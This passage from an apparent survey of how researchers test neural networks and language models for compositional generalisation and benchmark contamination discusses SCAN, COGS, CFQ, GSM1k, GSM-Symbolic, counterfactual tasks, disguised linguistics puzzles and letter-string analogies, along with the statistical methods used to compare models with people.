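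The "boy" result also depends on when Elman tested the network. Someone who stopped training after 5,000 steps, or long after 10,000, would have reported that the network could not generalise. Researchers therefore have to choose the stopping point without using the test combinations.

### SCAN: a new verb and longer commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduces a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network has to turn each command into a list of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP (turn left, then jump), and "jump around left" becomes four left turns with a jump after each.

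| Test | A training item | A test item | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New verb, "jump" | walk twice → WALK WALK | jump twice → JUMP JUMP | 1.2% |
| New verb, "turn left" | walk twice → WALK WALK | turn left twice → LTURN LTURN | 90.3% |
| Longer commands | jump around left twice (16 actions) | jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice (25 actions) | 20.8% |

In the new-verb tests, the training data also contain the verb by itself ("jump" → JUMP), repeated until it makes up about a tenth of all training steps. In the test of longer commands, the training commands require at most 22 actions and the test commands require 24 to 48.

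On a random split with 80% of the commands in training, the best network scored 99.8%. One network still scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. These networks could therefore recombine parts that appeared in many combinations in training, but not a verb that appeared only by itself.

"Turn left" was much easier than "jump" because its action, LTURN, occurs in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurs in training only in the answer to "jump". The network is therefore trained to combine LTURN with other actions, but not JUMP.

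Even with 90% accuracy on "turn left", the network does not seem to be applying a rule. In one run, it correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the first command would almost certainly understand the second.

The networks failed on longer commands partly because they stopped producing actions at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Its accuracy still fell with length, from 96% for lists of 24 actions to 23% for lists of 48.

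### COGS: a noun in a new grammatical role

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used sentences closer to ordinary English. The network reads a sentence and writes a formula for its meaning. For "A cat smiled" the formula is

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

It means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an act of smiling by x₁. The numbers are the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero.

One training sentence is "A hedgehog ate the cake", and "hedgehog" appears nowhere else in the training data. A test sentence is "The baby liked the hedgehog", where the noun is the object instead of the subject. The network has seen many other nouns in both roles.

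COGS has 21 kinds of test item, with 1,000 sentences of each. Eighteen of them put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it did not occur in training, as with the hedgehog. The other three need a new structure. One kind uses phrases such as "the cake on the plate", which training includes only as objects, as subjects: "The cake on the table burned". The other two nest phrases more deeply than any training sentence does.

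Kim and Linzen trained three types of network. All of them got 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences right but averaged only 16% to 35% on the new combinations. Scores on the new structures were at or near zero. Raising the number of training sentences for words like "hedgehog" from one to 100 improved the word-level scores considerably.

The overall COGS score can be misleading because the test has far more items on new uses of words than on new structures. A model that failed on every new structure could still score 86% by getting everything else right.

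### CFQ: familiar parts in different combinations

SCAN and COGS withhold hand-picked words or structures from the training set. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, instead measured how much the combinations in the training and test sets differ, and split the data to make that difference as large as possible. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people and companies behind them. The network has to translate each question into a database query.

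"Measuring Compositional Generalization" calls the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. In its simplest example, the training questions include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". The test questions include "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets contain the same names, verbs and question types, but the training set uses "direct" in the "who" question and "produce" in the yes/no question, and the test set does the reverse.

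To measure the difference, let p_k be the share of atom or compound k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. The divergence is

D = 1 − Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds, they set it to 0.1, so that whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often. They also give overlapping compounds less weight, which the invented example below leaves out.

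Suppose a dataset has only two question types and two verbs. In pairing A, half the questions are "Who directed ...?" and half are "Did ... produce ...?". In pairing B, half are "Who produced ...?" and half are "Did ... direct ...?". Both pairings contain each atom (a question type or a verb) equally often, so the atom divergence between the training and test sets is 0 however the tester mixes the pairings.

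| Training set, A / B | Test set, A / B | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 90% | 10% / 90% | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 0.15 |
| 99% / 1% | 10% / 90% | 0.30 |
| 100% / 0% | 10% / 90% | 0.87 |

For the second row, the sum is 0.9^0.1 · 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 · 0.9^0.9 = 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847. Removing the last 1% of pairing B from the training set raises the divergence from 0.30 to 0.87, because most of the test questions then use combinations the model hasn't seen.

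A program splits CFQ by adding questions one at a time to the training or test set, each time choosing the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. The hardest splits have an atom divergence of 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7. Three types of network scored between 97% and 99% on a random split, but averaged 15% to 19% on these splits. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. A common mistake was to leave out part of the question, such as the word "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?".

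With this method, the tester does not have to guess which combinations will be difficult. Kim and Linzen object that the resulting split may not correspond to any clear linguistic difference, whereas in COGS the critical combination has a name and never occurs in training. This objection matters most to someone who wants to know why a model failed. Splits with the same divergence can also differ a lot in difficulty. The networks scored 29% to 37% on the first of the three hardest splits, so they must have done much worse on the other two.

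Keysers and colleagues also usefully advise choosing training settings on a random split, as they did. Choosing them on questions with the new combinations would have fitted the model to that particular kind of novelty. The same precaution would solve the problem with the stopping point in Elman's experiment.

### Later scores

The low scores above come from small networks from 2017 to 2020 that were trained only on the benchmark's own data. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretrained models did much better on SCAN and COGS, with T5 scoring about 83% on COGS. In later work, networks without pretraining also came close to perfect on the word-level items, in some cases just through changes to the training settings. The original 16% to 35% is therefore a poor estimate of what even those types of network could do.

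T5's overall score of 83% combined 96% on new uses of words with 5% on new structures. Three larger versions of T5 all scored below 1% on new structures. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites similar results for other models, with nearly 90% on words and nearly 0% on structures. With a simpler format for the formulas, the figures were over 95% and 10%.

The format may matter more than that. *ReCOGS* traces the failures on COGS to incidental features of its formulas that have no bearing on meaning. For example, COGS numbers words by position, so a longer subject changes the numbers of everything after it. Kim and Linzen had checked the errors on deeply nested sentences and found that only 0.5% were formulas with the right structure and the wrong numbers. In 90% of the errors, the network had stopped too early. But that check does not rule out that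 the numbering made the structures harder to learn.

In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, presented in November 2025, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts still describe one COGS task on which models generally succeed and another on which no model at the time made any progress. They argue that the difference comes from the tasks themselves. Models have improved much in the year since, so the finding may not apply to current ones. All three benchmarks have also been public for years, so a high score from a new model would need a check for leakage.

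### Too few verbs to learn from

In the "jump" test, the training data combines only three verbs, "walk", "run" and "look", with other words. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) suspected that three verbs were too few for a network to learn that all verbs work alike. They added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" to the training data, and removed other commands so that the total did not grow. "Jump" still occurred only by itself, and the test commands did not change.

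Accuracy rose with the number of verbs until it was nearly perfect. The best transformer also got 94.5% right when ten verbs, including "jump", occurred only by themselves. The network did poorly, though, when most of the extra verbs appeared in only one combined command each. Similarly, Liu and Hulden's inflection model failed on new words when it had learned from too few different ones.

Patel and colleagues also found a likely reason. As they added verbs, the network's vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs. In Lake and Baroni's original experiment, the command most similar to "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73, but the one most similar to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network had apparently not represented "jump" as similar to the other verbs, so what it had learned about "walk twice" did not carry over.

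Another experiment, by Patel and colleagues, supports this explanation. They trained a transformer on 50 other verbs and then on the original SCAN data. The transformer did very badly on "jump" when they let all its weights change in the second stage, but was nearly perfect when they let only the layers that represent the input words and output actions change. It could already combine verbs with "twice" and "left", and only had to learn that "jump" was a verb.

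Patel and colleagues conclude that earlier work underestimated standard networks, and for new verbs this seems right. Lake and Baroni had themselves suggested that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They tested this by adding combined "jump" commands to the training data, and accuracy was 38% with eight such commands and 88% with 32. Adding other verbs is a better test, because the network still sees no combined "jump" commands in training. But Patel and colleagues did not solve the problem of longer commands, which needs a different kind of generalisation.

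A network could reach near-perfect accuracy on "jump" without having a rule, because all SCAN verbs combine with other words in the same way and treating "jump" like the most similar verb would always work.

### Held-out words that the model has already seen

A benchmark that withholds "hedgehog" as an object from its own training data cannot withhold it from a model's pretraining data. T5 was pretrained on a large collection of web pages, which surely includes sentences about people seeing, liking and feeding hedgehogs. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, therefore replaced such words in COGS with something that could not have appeared in T5's pretraining data.

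In one version of their test, Kim and colleagues used strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that none occurred in T5's training text. In the other, they added new tokens to the model, each with a new vector. T5's overall score fell from 83% to between 64% and 69% with the strings, and to between 6% and 32% with the new vectors. They conclude that exposure during pretraining had inflated the original score.

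A strange string could also be hard because T5 has to process "bahufowu" as several pieces and reproduce it exactly, and it might fail at this whatever role the word plays. Prasada and Pinker had the same worry about *ploamph*, and trained a network to copy the stems. Kim and colleagues controlled for this with sentences that use the new words in their familiar role. If training contains "The bahufowu ate the cake", the control item is "The bahufowu ate the donut", while the test item is "The girl saw the bahufowu".

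| Replacement for the held-out words | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| None (real words) | 97% | 96% |
| Long random strings (rkijtgjqamjtwsmcbi) | 78% | 79% |
| Short random strings (dvalcxw) | 75% | 80% |
| Long pronounceable strings (tayutenotipevobe) | 74% | 80% |
| Short pronounceable strings (bahufowu) | 70% | 74% |
| New vectors, random starting values | 79% | 37% |
| New vectors, average of existing ones | 38% | 7% |

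The figures leave out the new structures, so that the two columns are comparable.

With strings, T5 did no worse in the new role than in the familiar one. If the original score had been high because T5 had seen the word "hedgehog" used as an object, removing that advantage should have lowered the score more in the new role. The strings seem to be harder for T5 in both roles, which alone could explain the drop. The control sentences do not match the test sentences one for one, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the results do not support the claim that exposure to the withheld role had inflated the original score.

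With new vectors that started at random values, by contrast, accuracy fell from 79% in the familiar role to 37% in the new one. Kim and colleagues are right that strangeness cannot account for this gap. They also showed that T5 could produce the new tokens, since about 97% of its answers contained one.

The gap's implications for ordinary words are less clear. A small version of T5 without pretraining scored 90% in the familiar role and 87% in the new one, using the same kind of new vectors. After full pretraining, the same design scored 80% and 33%. So pretraining made it harder for the network to use a new vector flexibly, perhaps because the vector did not resemble those the network had learned to process. This weakness matters to anyone who adds tokens to a trained model, but it does not show whether T5 handled "hedgehog" by remembering sentences about hedgehogs.

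Orhan's results also suggest that exposure to the tested combinations does not fully explain the benefit of pretraining. Models pretrained only on text in languages other than English, or only on program code, also did much better on SCAN and COGS than models without pretraining, though they can have seen few English sentences with "hedgehog" as an object.

A more direct control would be to continue T5's pretraining on text in which half the strings occur only as subjects and the other half occur equally often as subjects and objects. All the strings would then be equally familiar. If T5 did better in the COGS object test on the half it had seen as objects, the difference would measure the effect of exposure to the withheld role.

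Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, also replaced words and found that pretrained models performed worse as a result, while models without pretraining did not. This confirms the drop but not its cause. A network without pretraining has seen neither "hedgehog" nor "bahufowu" before training, so swapping them should make no difference under either explanation.

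The same problem arises for models that match images with captions. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (2026), Peng, Uselis and colleagues built a synthetic test for which they knew the pairings of object and property a model had seen in training. Accuracy fell step by step as more of the pairings in an item were new. For public benchmarks, they estimated exposure from overlap with COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Grading items by exposure avoids strange words, but it requires the training data or a good substitute.

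### Benchmarks that rank models differently

If SCAN, COGS and similar tests all measured one ability, they should put models in roughly the same order. Sun and colleagues compared six types of model on 18 splits of four datasets. They measured agreement between two splits with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

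The average τ between different splits was 0.22, so about 61% of the pairs were in the same order under two splits, where chance is 50%. Repeating the same split with different random seeds gave a τ of 0.76, so chance differences between training runs explain only part of the disagreement. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a τ above 0.7.

The choice of benchmark can greatly affect how well a model appears to handle new combinations. The pretrained models T5 and BART scored similarly on COGS (83% and 79%), but on SCAN's "jump" test T5 scored 95% and BART 0.4%. Someone who tested BART only on SCAN would think that it could not form new combinations at all.

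Across datasets, splits made in the same way did not agree much better than splits made in different ways. The source of the sentences mattered more. Splits of the two datasets written by people had an average τ of 0.54 with each other, compared with 0.22 among splits of the artificial datasets and 0.19 between the two groups. These averages are rough because they come from only six models, but a tester who wants to know how a model will handle people's questions should probably prefer questions that people wrote, even though their combinations are harder to control.

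## Rewriting benchmark tasks for models trained on most public text

Testers can withhold a word or a combination only from training data they control. A large language model may have trained on any benchmark published on the web, including the answers. Testers therefore usually rewrite the benchmark, changing something the model may have seen but keeping the reasoning that leads to the answer.

The tester then measures the drop in accuracy:

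drop = accuracy on the original items − accuracy on the rewritten items

As with distant items, a drop in score may just mean that the rewritten items are harder. Testing people on both versions helps to check this. If people find the new version as easy as the old one, the difficulty probably hasn't changed much.

A rewrite can be as small as a new problem of the same kind or as large as a new order for the alphabet. Bigger changes rule out more shortcuts but make it harder to keep the difficulty the same.

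### Fresh problems of the same kind

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models got over 95% of them right, and many researchers suspected that the problems had leaked into training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) therefore had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

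In one GSM8k problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must find how many pages he writes in a year (624). In one GSM1k problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, and the solver must find the selling price per share that gives a total profit of $24 ($44). Both problems need only basic arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers. They asked 19 people to pick out the new problem from groups of four old problems and one new one. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, where chance is 20%. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

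Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some of them had partly memorised it. But even Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it cannot have been relying on memorised answers alone.

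The leading models may have had no drop because their developers removed GSM8k from the training data, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have removed GSM8k from that model's training data alone.

GSM1k problems are novel only in the weakest sense, because the web has many similar school problems. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so a newer model may have trained on it.

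### Changed names and numbers

A template can produce many versions of one problem that all need the same steps. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 GSM8k problems and generated 50 versions of each. In an invented example, a problem asking how many pages of letters James writes in a year could become one about Nadia, who writes five-page letters to four friends three times a week. The solver still multiplies four numbers, but the answer is now 3,120.

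They also made a set called GSM-NoOp, whose problems contain an extra clause that does not affect the answer. These are some of their scores:

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 20.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

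All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how newer models perform. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as a sign that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. This would happen if models had memorised answers, because the old answer stays correct when a name changes but usually not when a number does. It would also happen if some models were bad at arithmetic with the new numbers.

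There is good evidence for the arithmetic explanation in Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They measured the numbers in each problem by

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

where the sum runs over the whole numbers written as digits. If the two letter problems give the pages and friends in digits, and everything else in words, γ rises from 0.78 (for 3 and 2) to 1.30 (for 5 and 4). Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers in a similar range, but Długosz and colleagues found that they were systematically larger in the new versions.

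They also retested 20 of the 25 models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · V + u_t

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and u_t is an adjustment for template t. Without that adjustment, 50 versions of one problem would count as 50 unrelated problems. The change from original to new version (b₁) was significant for only eight models. For four of them, it was no longer significant once Długosz and colleagues accounted for the size of the numbers.

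A non-significant result doesn't show that there was no drop, and 100 original problems are too few to detect a small one reliably. Mirzadeh and colleagues had pointed out that 21 of the 25 models scored unusually well on the originals. That could still be chance, because all 25 models took the same 100 problems. If those happened to have easier numbers than their new versions, nearly every model would score lower on the new versions.

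Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results would not be significant under the assumptions that Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov make in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), but they prefer their own assumptions. Some of the published scores also look wrong. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the original problems, but the table lists both models at exactly 25.6% on the new ones.

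### Irrelevant clauses

The largest drops in accuracy came from the irrelevant clauses. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The correct total is 190, but two models subtracted the small kiwis and answered 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each was irrelevant, and accepted 117. In one rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets were later reclassified as two-pointers, which could well change the total.

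With all clauses included, the drops were about as large as in 2024. With only the 117 accepted clauses, every model's drop was between 0 and 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since this was also true of GPT-4o, ambiguous clauses may explain much of the original result, and progress since 2024 may not be the only reason the drops shrank.

The filter may have removed the clauses that models find hardest to ignore, because GPT-5.5 kept only those it recognised as irrelevant, and recognising irrelevant clauses is the ability under test. When a second model judged the clauses, it kept 36% instead of 12%, and the drops were still close to zero, which is somewhat reassuring. Human judges would be better. The sample is also small. With 117 problems, the margin of error for a model that gets about 95% right is about four points either way.

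### Changed conventions

Changing only the numbers in a problem still leaves a familiar kind of problem. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules normally assumed in 11 tasks. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, which has no digit 9. The method of adding and carrying is the same, but memorised base-ten sums no longer help.

A model might fail because it ignored the instruction to use base nine. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question that a model can answer only if it has understood the new rule. For addition, the model had to give the next number after a given one. The table shows GPT-4's results with a prompt to think step by step, except on the check, which did not include that instruction.

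| Base | Addition, no examples | Addition, 16 worked examples | Next-number check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

GPT-4 did worse in bases 9 and 11 than in bases 8 and 16, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. A tester who measured novelty by distance from base 10 would therefore have predicted the wrong order. Wu and colleagues suggest that bases 8 and 16 are more common in training text.

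Wu and colleagues emphasise that the worked examples did not close the gap completely. The size of the improvement seems at least as important, since 16 examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base nine from 38.6% to 88.4%. The model apparently had most of the ability it needed but did not use it reliably without examples.

The chess task is stronger evidence that the model depends on familiar conditions. GPT-4 had to say whether a four-move opening was legal. It was right 87.8% of the time with the normal starting position, but only 53.6% with the knights and bishops swapped, where guessing gives 50%. It had correctly answered every check question about where the pieces started.

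Wu and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear how much of each drop came from the changed tasks being harder. Most people would also add more slowly in base nine, and would probably make more mistakes under time pressure. The changed rules are also sometimes familiar. PaLM-2, an older Google model, did better at one spatial task when north and south were swapped (95%, against 84% with the usual directions), perhaps because some programming tools measure height downwards. All these scores are from 2023 models and are no guide to how current ones perform.

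### Disguised spelling in language puzzles

Contestants in a linguistics olympiad get words or sentences in a language they don't know, with translations, and have to work out its rules. A language model may already know the language. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by changing the spelling in 82 problems from the UK olympiad.

They could not just replace letters at random, because the rules often depend on sounds. The Turkish ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i and -suz after o or u. Here is an invented disguise that swaps the pair e and i with the pair o and u, and also replaces the consonants:

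| Meaning | Turkish | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| house | ev | ok |
| without a house | evsiz | okmup |
| salt | tuz | dip |
| without salt | tuzsuz | dipmip |

The ending still depends on the last vowel, so a solver can find the rule in the same way, but knowing Turkish doesn't help. If the replacements had split up the vowel pairs, the pattern would have been much harder to see. Specialists therefore wrote separate replacement rules for every problem, and two medallists from the international olympiad confirmed that a sample of the problems could still be solved by the same steps.

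The best score fell from about 59% on the original problems to 48%, achieved by GPT-5, on the disguised ones. To see whether the disguise itself made the problems harder, Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either an original or a disguised version of one of six fairly easy problems. People did 5.7 points worse on the disguised versions, and models trained to reason at length did 5.8 points worse on the same six problems.

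On those problems, then, the reasoning models showed no sign of relying more than people did on knowing the language. The larger overall drop may come from the harder problems, but nobody tested people on those.

Other evidence does suggest that models use what they know of a language. When Khouja and colleagues removed the examples needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. It answered one of the original questions by translating a sentence into Welsh. On harder problems, the disguise also lowered models' scores more in languages with more speakers. Scores fell by a similar amount when the disguise was applied to five problems from 2025 that the olympiad had not yet put online, so memorised solutions cannot fully explain the drop.

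The disguised words also give the tokenizer unusual strings to split, which could itself lower scores. To test this, Khouja and colleagues had the model Aya-23-35B read the words letter by letter. Its scores did not improve, and they conclude that the drop on disguised problems has other causes. But the gap between original and disguised problems shrank from 3.7 points to 1.8, and to 0.6 when they put dashes between the letters, so normal tokenization may explain part of the gap. The model never scored above 9%, so this test is weak evidence either way.

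Newer models are much better at puzzles of this kind. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested 15 models without computing limits on unseen problems from the 2026 international olympiad. Official jury members graded the answers by the same rules as the contestants', and Claude Opus 4.8 scored high enough for a gold medal. The languages were not disguised, so this score is not comparable with GPT-5's 48%, and it doesn't show how much Claude benefited from knowing related languages. Testing the model on disguised versions of the same problems would help to measure that benefit.

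The same idea works for factual questions. *SynthWorlds* describes two sets of documents with the same connections between people, places and things. One uses real names and the other invented ones, so only the first lets a model use facts it learned in training.

### Shuffled alphabets and the dispute about counting

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change into another and makes the same change to a new string. If a b c d becomes a b c e, then i j k l should become i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on several kinds of analogy, including this one.

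Critics replied that the model had seen the alphabet in order many times. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) therefore shuffled the alphabet and used larger steps between letters. One shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n. If x y l k becomes x y l w, then b f z t should become b f z n, because n follows t in the new order. With a step of two, x y l k would become x y l b. The models did worse on the new problems.

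In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) compared people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on analogy problems using several alphabets. People's accuracy fell much less than the models' when the alphabet changed. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was less general than people's.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave a different explanation. To use a shuffled alphabet, a model has to work out where each letter comes in the list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could use code, and significantly worse when it couldn't.

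Lewis and Mitchell had already checked whether the models could name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet, and they mostly could. This is evidence against the simplest version of the counting explanation. But an analogy needs several such steps, and a hypothetical model that gets 95% of single steps right would complete five in a row only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Testing single steps therefore can't rule out the possibility that small errors add up.

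In Webb and colleagues' experiment, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the use of code. The prompt for the plain version asked for only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning and usually did. The improvement could have come from the extra reasoning instead of the counting. Testing a version that could reason at length without code would have separated the two effects.

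Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. For example, someone who sees a b c d become a b c e might think the rule is "make the last letter e" and change i j k l to i j k e. GPT-4's errors therefore look somewhat like people's, though they may not have the same cause.

The best current models have little trouble with these problems. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 600 problems with a step of one and 600 with a step of two:

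| Model | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

With a step of two, every model except GLM-5.3 scored higher than the people in Webb and colleagues' experiment, who got 51.5% right. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the easier problems at its lowest effort setting, so the amount of reasoning matters.

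An overall score again obscures large differences between kinds of problem. One of the six kinds asks the solver to repair a sequence, such as changing x y l e w to x y l k w. With a step of two, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% of these right but averaged about 75% on the other five kinds.

Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet and the problem set of Webb and colleagues, who had made their code public. New models may therefore have trained on problems that were meant to be unfamiliar. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters, so a tester can easily use a new alphabet each time. Long and colleagues also did not report scores for the ordinary alphabet, so readers cannot tell how much the shuffling lowered performance, if at all.

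### Training a small model on known data

The methods described so far all leave some doubt about what the model has seen. A tester can remove that doubt by training a model from scratch on data made for the purpose, as Cacioli did with the artificial sentences about blickets. Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

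DataAlchemy is an abstract training environment in which the test items differ from the training data by task, length or format, and the tester knows exactly how each one differs. As an invented example, suppose all the training items move each letter one place along the alphabet and then reverse the word, so that "cat" becomes "dbu" and then "ubd". A new task might move the letters twice instead, giving "dbu" and then "ecv". A change of length might use longer words or more steps, and a change of format might reword the instruction.

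Zhao and colleagues report that the models' reasoning broke down outside the training distribution, and they call that reasoning "a brittle mirage". The design supports this conclusion well for the models they trained, because leakage is impossible and greater task difficulty is unlikely to explain a failure on a reworded instruction.

The result's implications for large models are much less clear. Training on only a few operations on letters gives a model little basis for treating them as steps that can go in any order. The networks tested on SCAN likewise handled a new verb well only after training on many others. Large models are trained on a vast range of procedures, instructions and formats, which may teach them to recombine steps in a way that narrow training cannot.

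If a small model can write fluent steps without having learned a general procedure, then fluent steps from a large model do not prove that it has learned one. To find out whether large models fail in the same way, researchers could repeat the experiment with larger models and more kinds of task in the training data, keeping the test items the same. If the failures became steadily less common, they would be a poor guide to large models, but if they persisted, the case for a general weakness would be much stronger.

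### Problems with no known answer

A model can't have copied the answer to a problem if nobody knows the answer. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked for the maximum number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in a plane. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

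This rules out a memorised answer more firmly than any rewritten benchmark can, but it does not show that the method was new. Almost any two 30-digit numbers have a product that nobody has written down, and a simple program can find it using the multiplication method taught in schools. A proof is far harder to find, but it too can rely on known techniques, combined in a new way. Much of human mathematics works like this, and it would still be an impressive kind of generalisation, though a different one from inventing a technique.

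In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and examined how they worked as well as whether they succeeded. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

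The two results are compatible because they concern different models and different work. A proof is also much easier to check than the quality of a research idea. A model could combine known methods well enough to settle an old conjecture and still rarely propose a new method. Epoch AI's finding is therefore weak evidence about the limits of the OpenAI model, and the proof is weak evidence that models do well at ordinary research.

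Open problems, as they are normally used, also make poor test sets. They have no familiar version to compare with, so the tester cannot measure a drop in performance. A developer can also try many problems and announce only the ones its model solves, and those successes would then be weak evidence of how often the model would solve other problems. Testers would do better to fix a list of open problems in advance and report every attempt. Specialists could then trace the main steps of each solution to earlier work and note any they could not find there.

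## Scoring the results against people, repeated runs and several test sets

Most testers use people's answers as the standard when a test item has no established answer, as with the past tense of "scride", one of Albright and Hayes's made-up verbs.

The simplest method is to count the most common human answer as correct, but this ignores how people's answers were divided. Suppose 55% of people give "scrided" as the past tense of the made-up verb "scride" and 45% give "scrode". A program that adds -ed to everything gets full marks on this verb, although nearly half of the people disagree with it. To detect such mismatches, testers compare the distribution of a model's answers with that of people's answers.

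### Measuring agreement with people

Testers measure a form's production probability, which is the share of participants who volunteer it, and its rating, which is the average score participants give it for how natural it sounds. Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann (2022) explain in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* that the words have to be made up because speakers already know the past tenses of real verbs, so they can't meaningfully say how likely the alternatives are.

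The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings of the same verbs:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of verbs and d is the difference between a verb's rank in the people's data and its rank in the model's. The result is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Testers calculate it separately for regular and irregular forms. Corkery and colleagues point out that if the two were pooled, a program that gave every regular form a probability of 1 and every irregular form 0 would correlate well with people.

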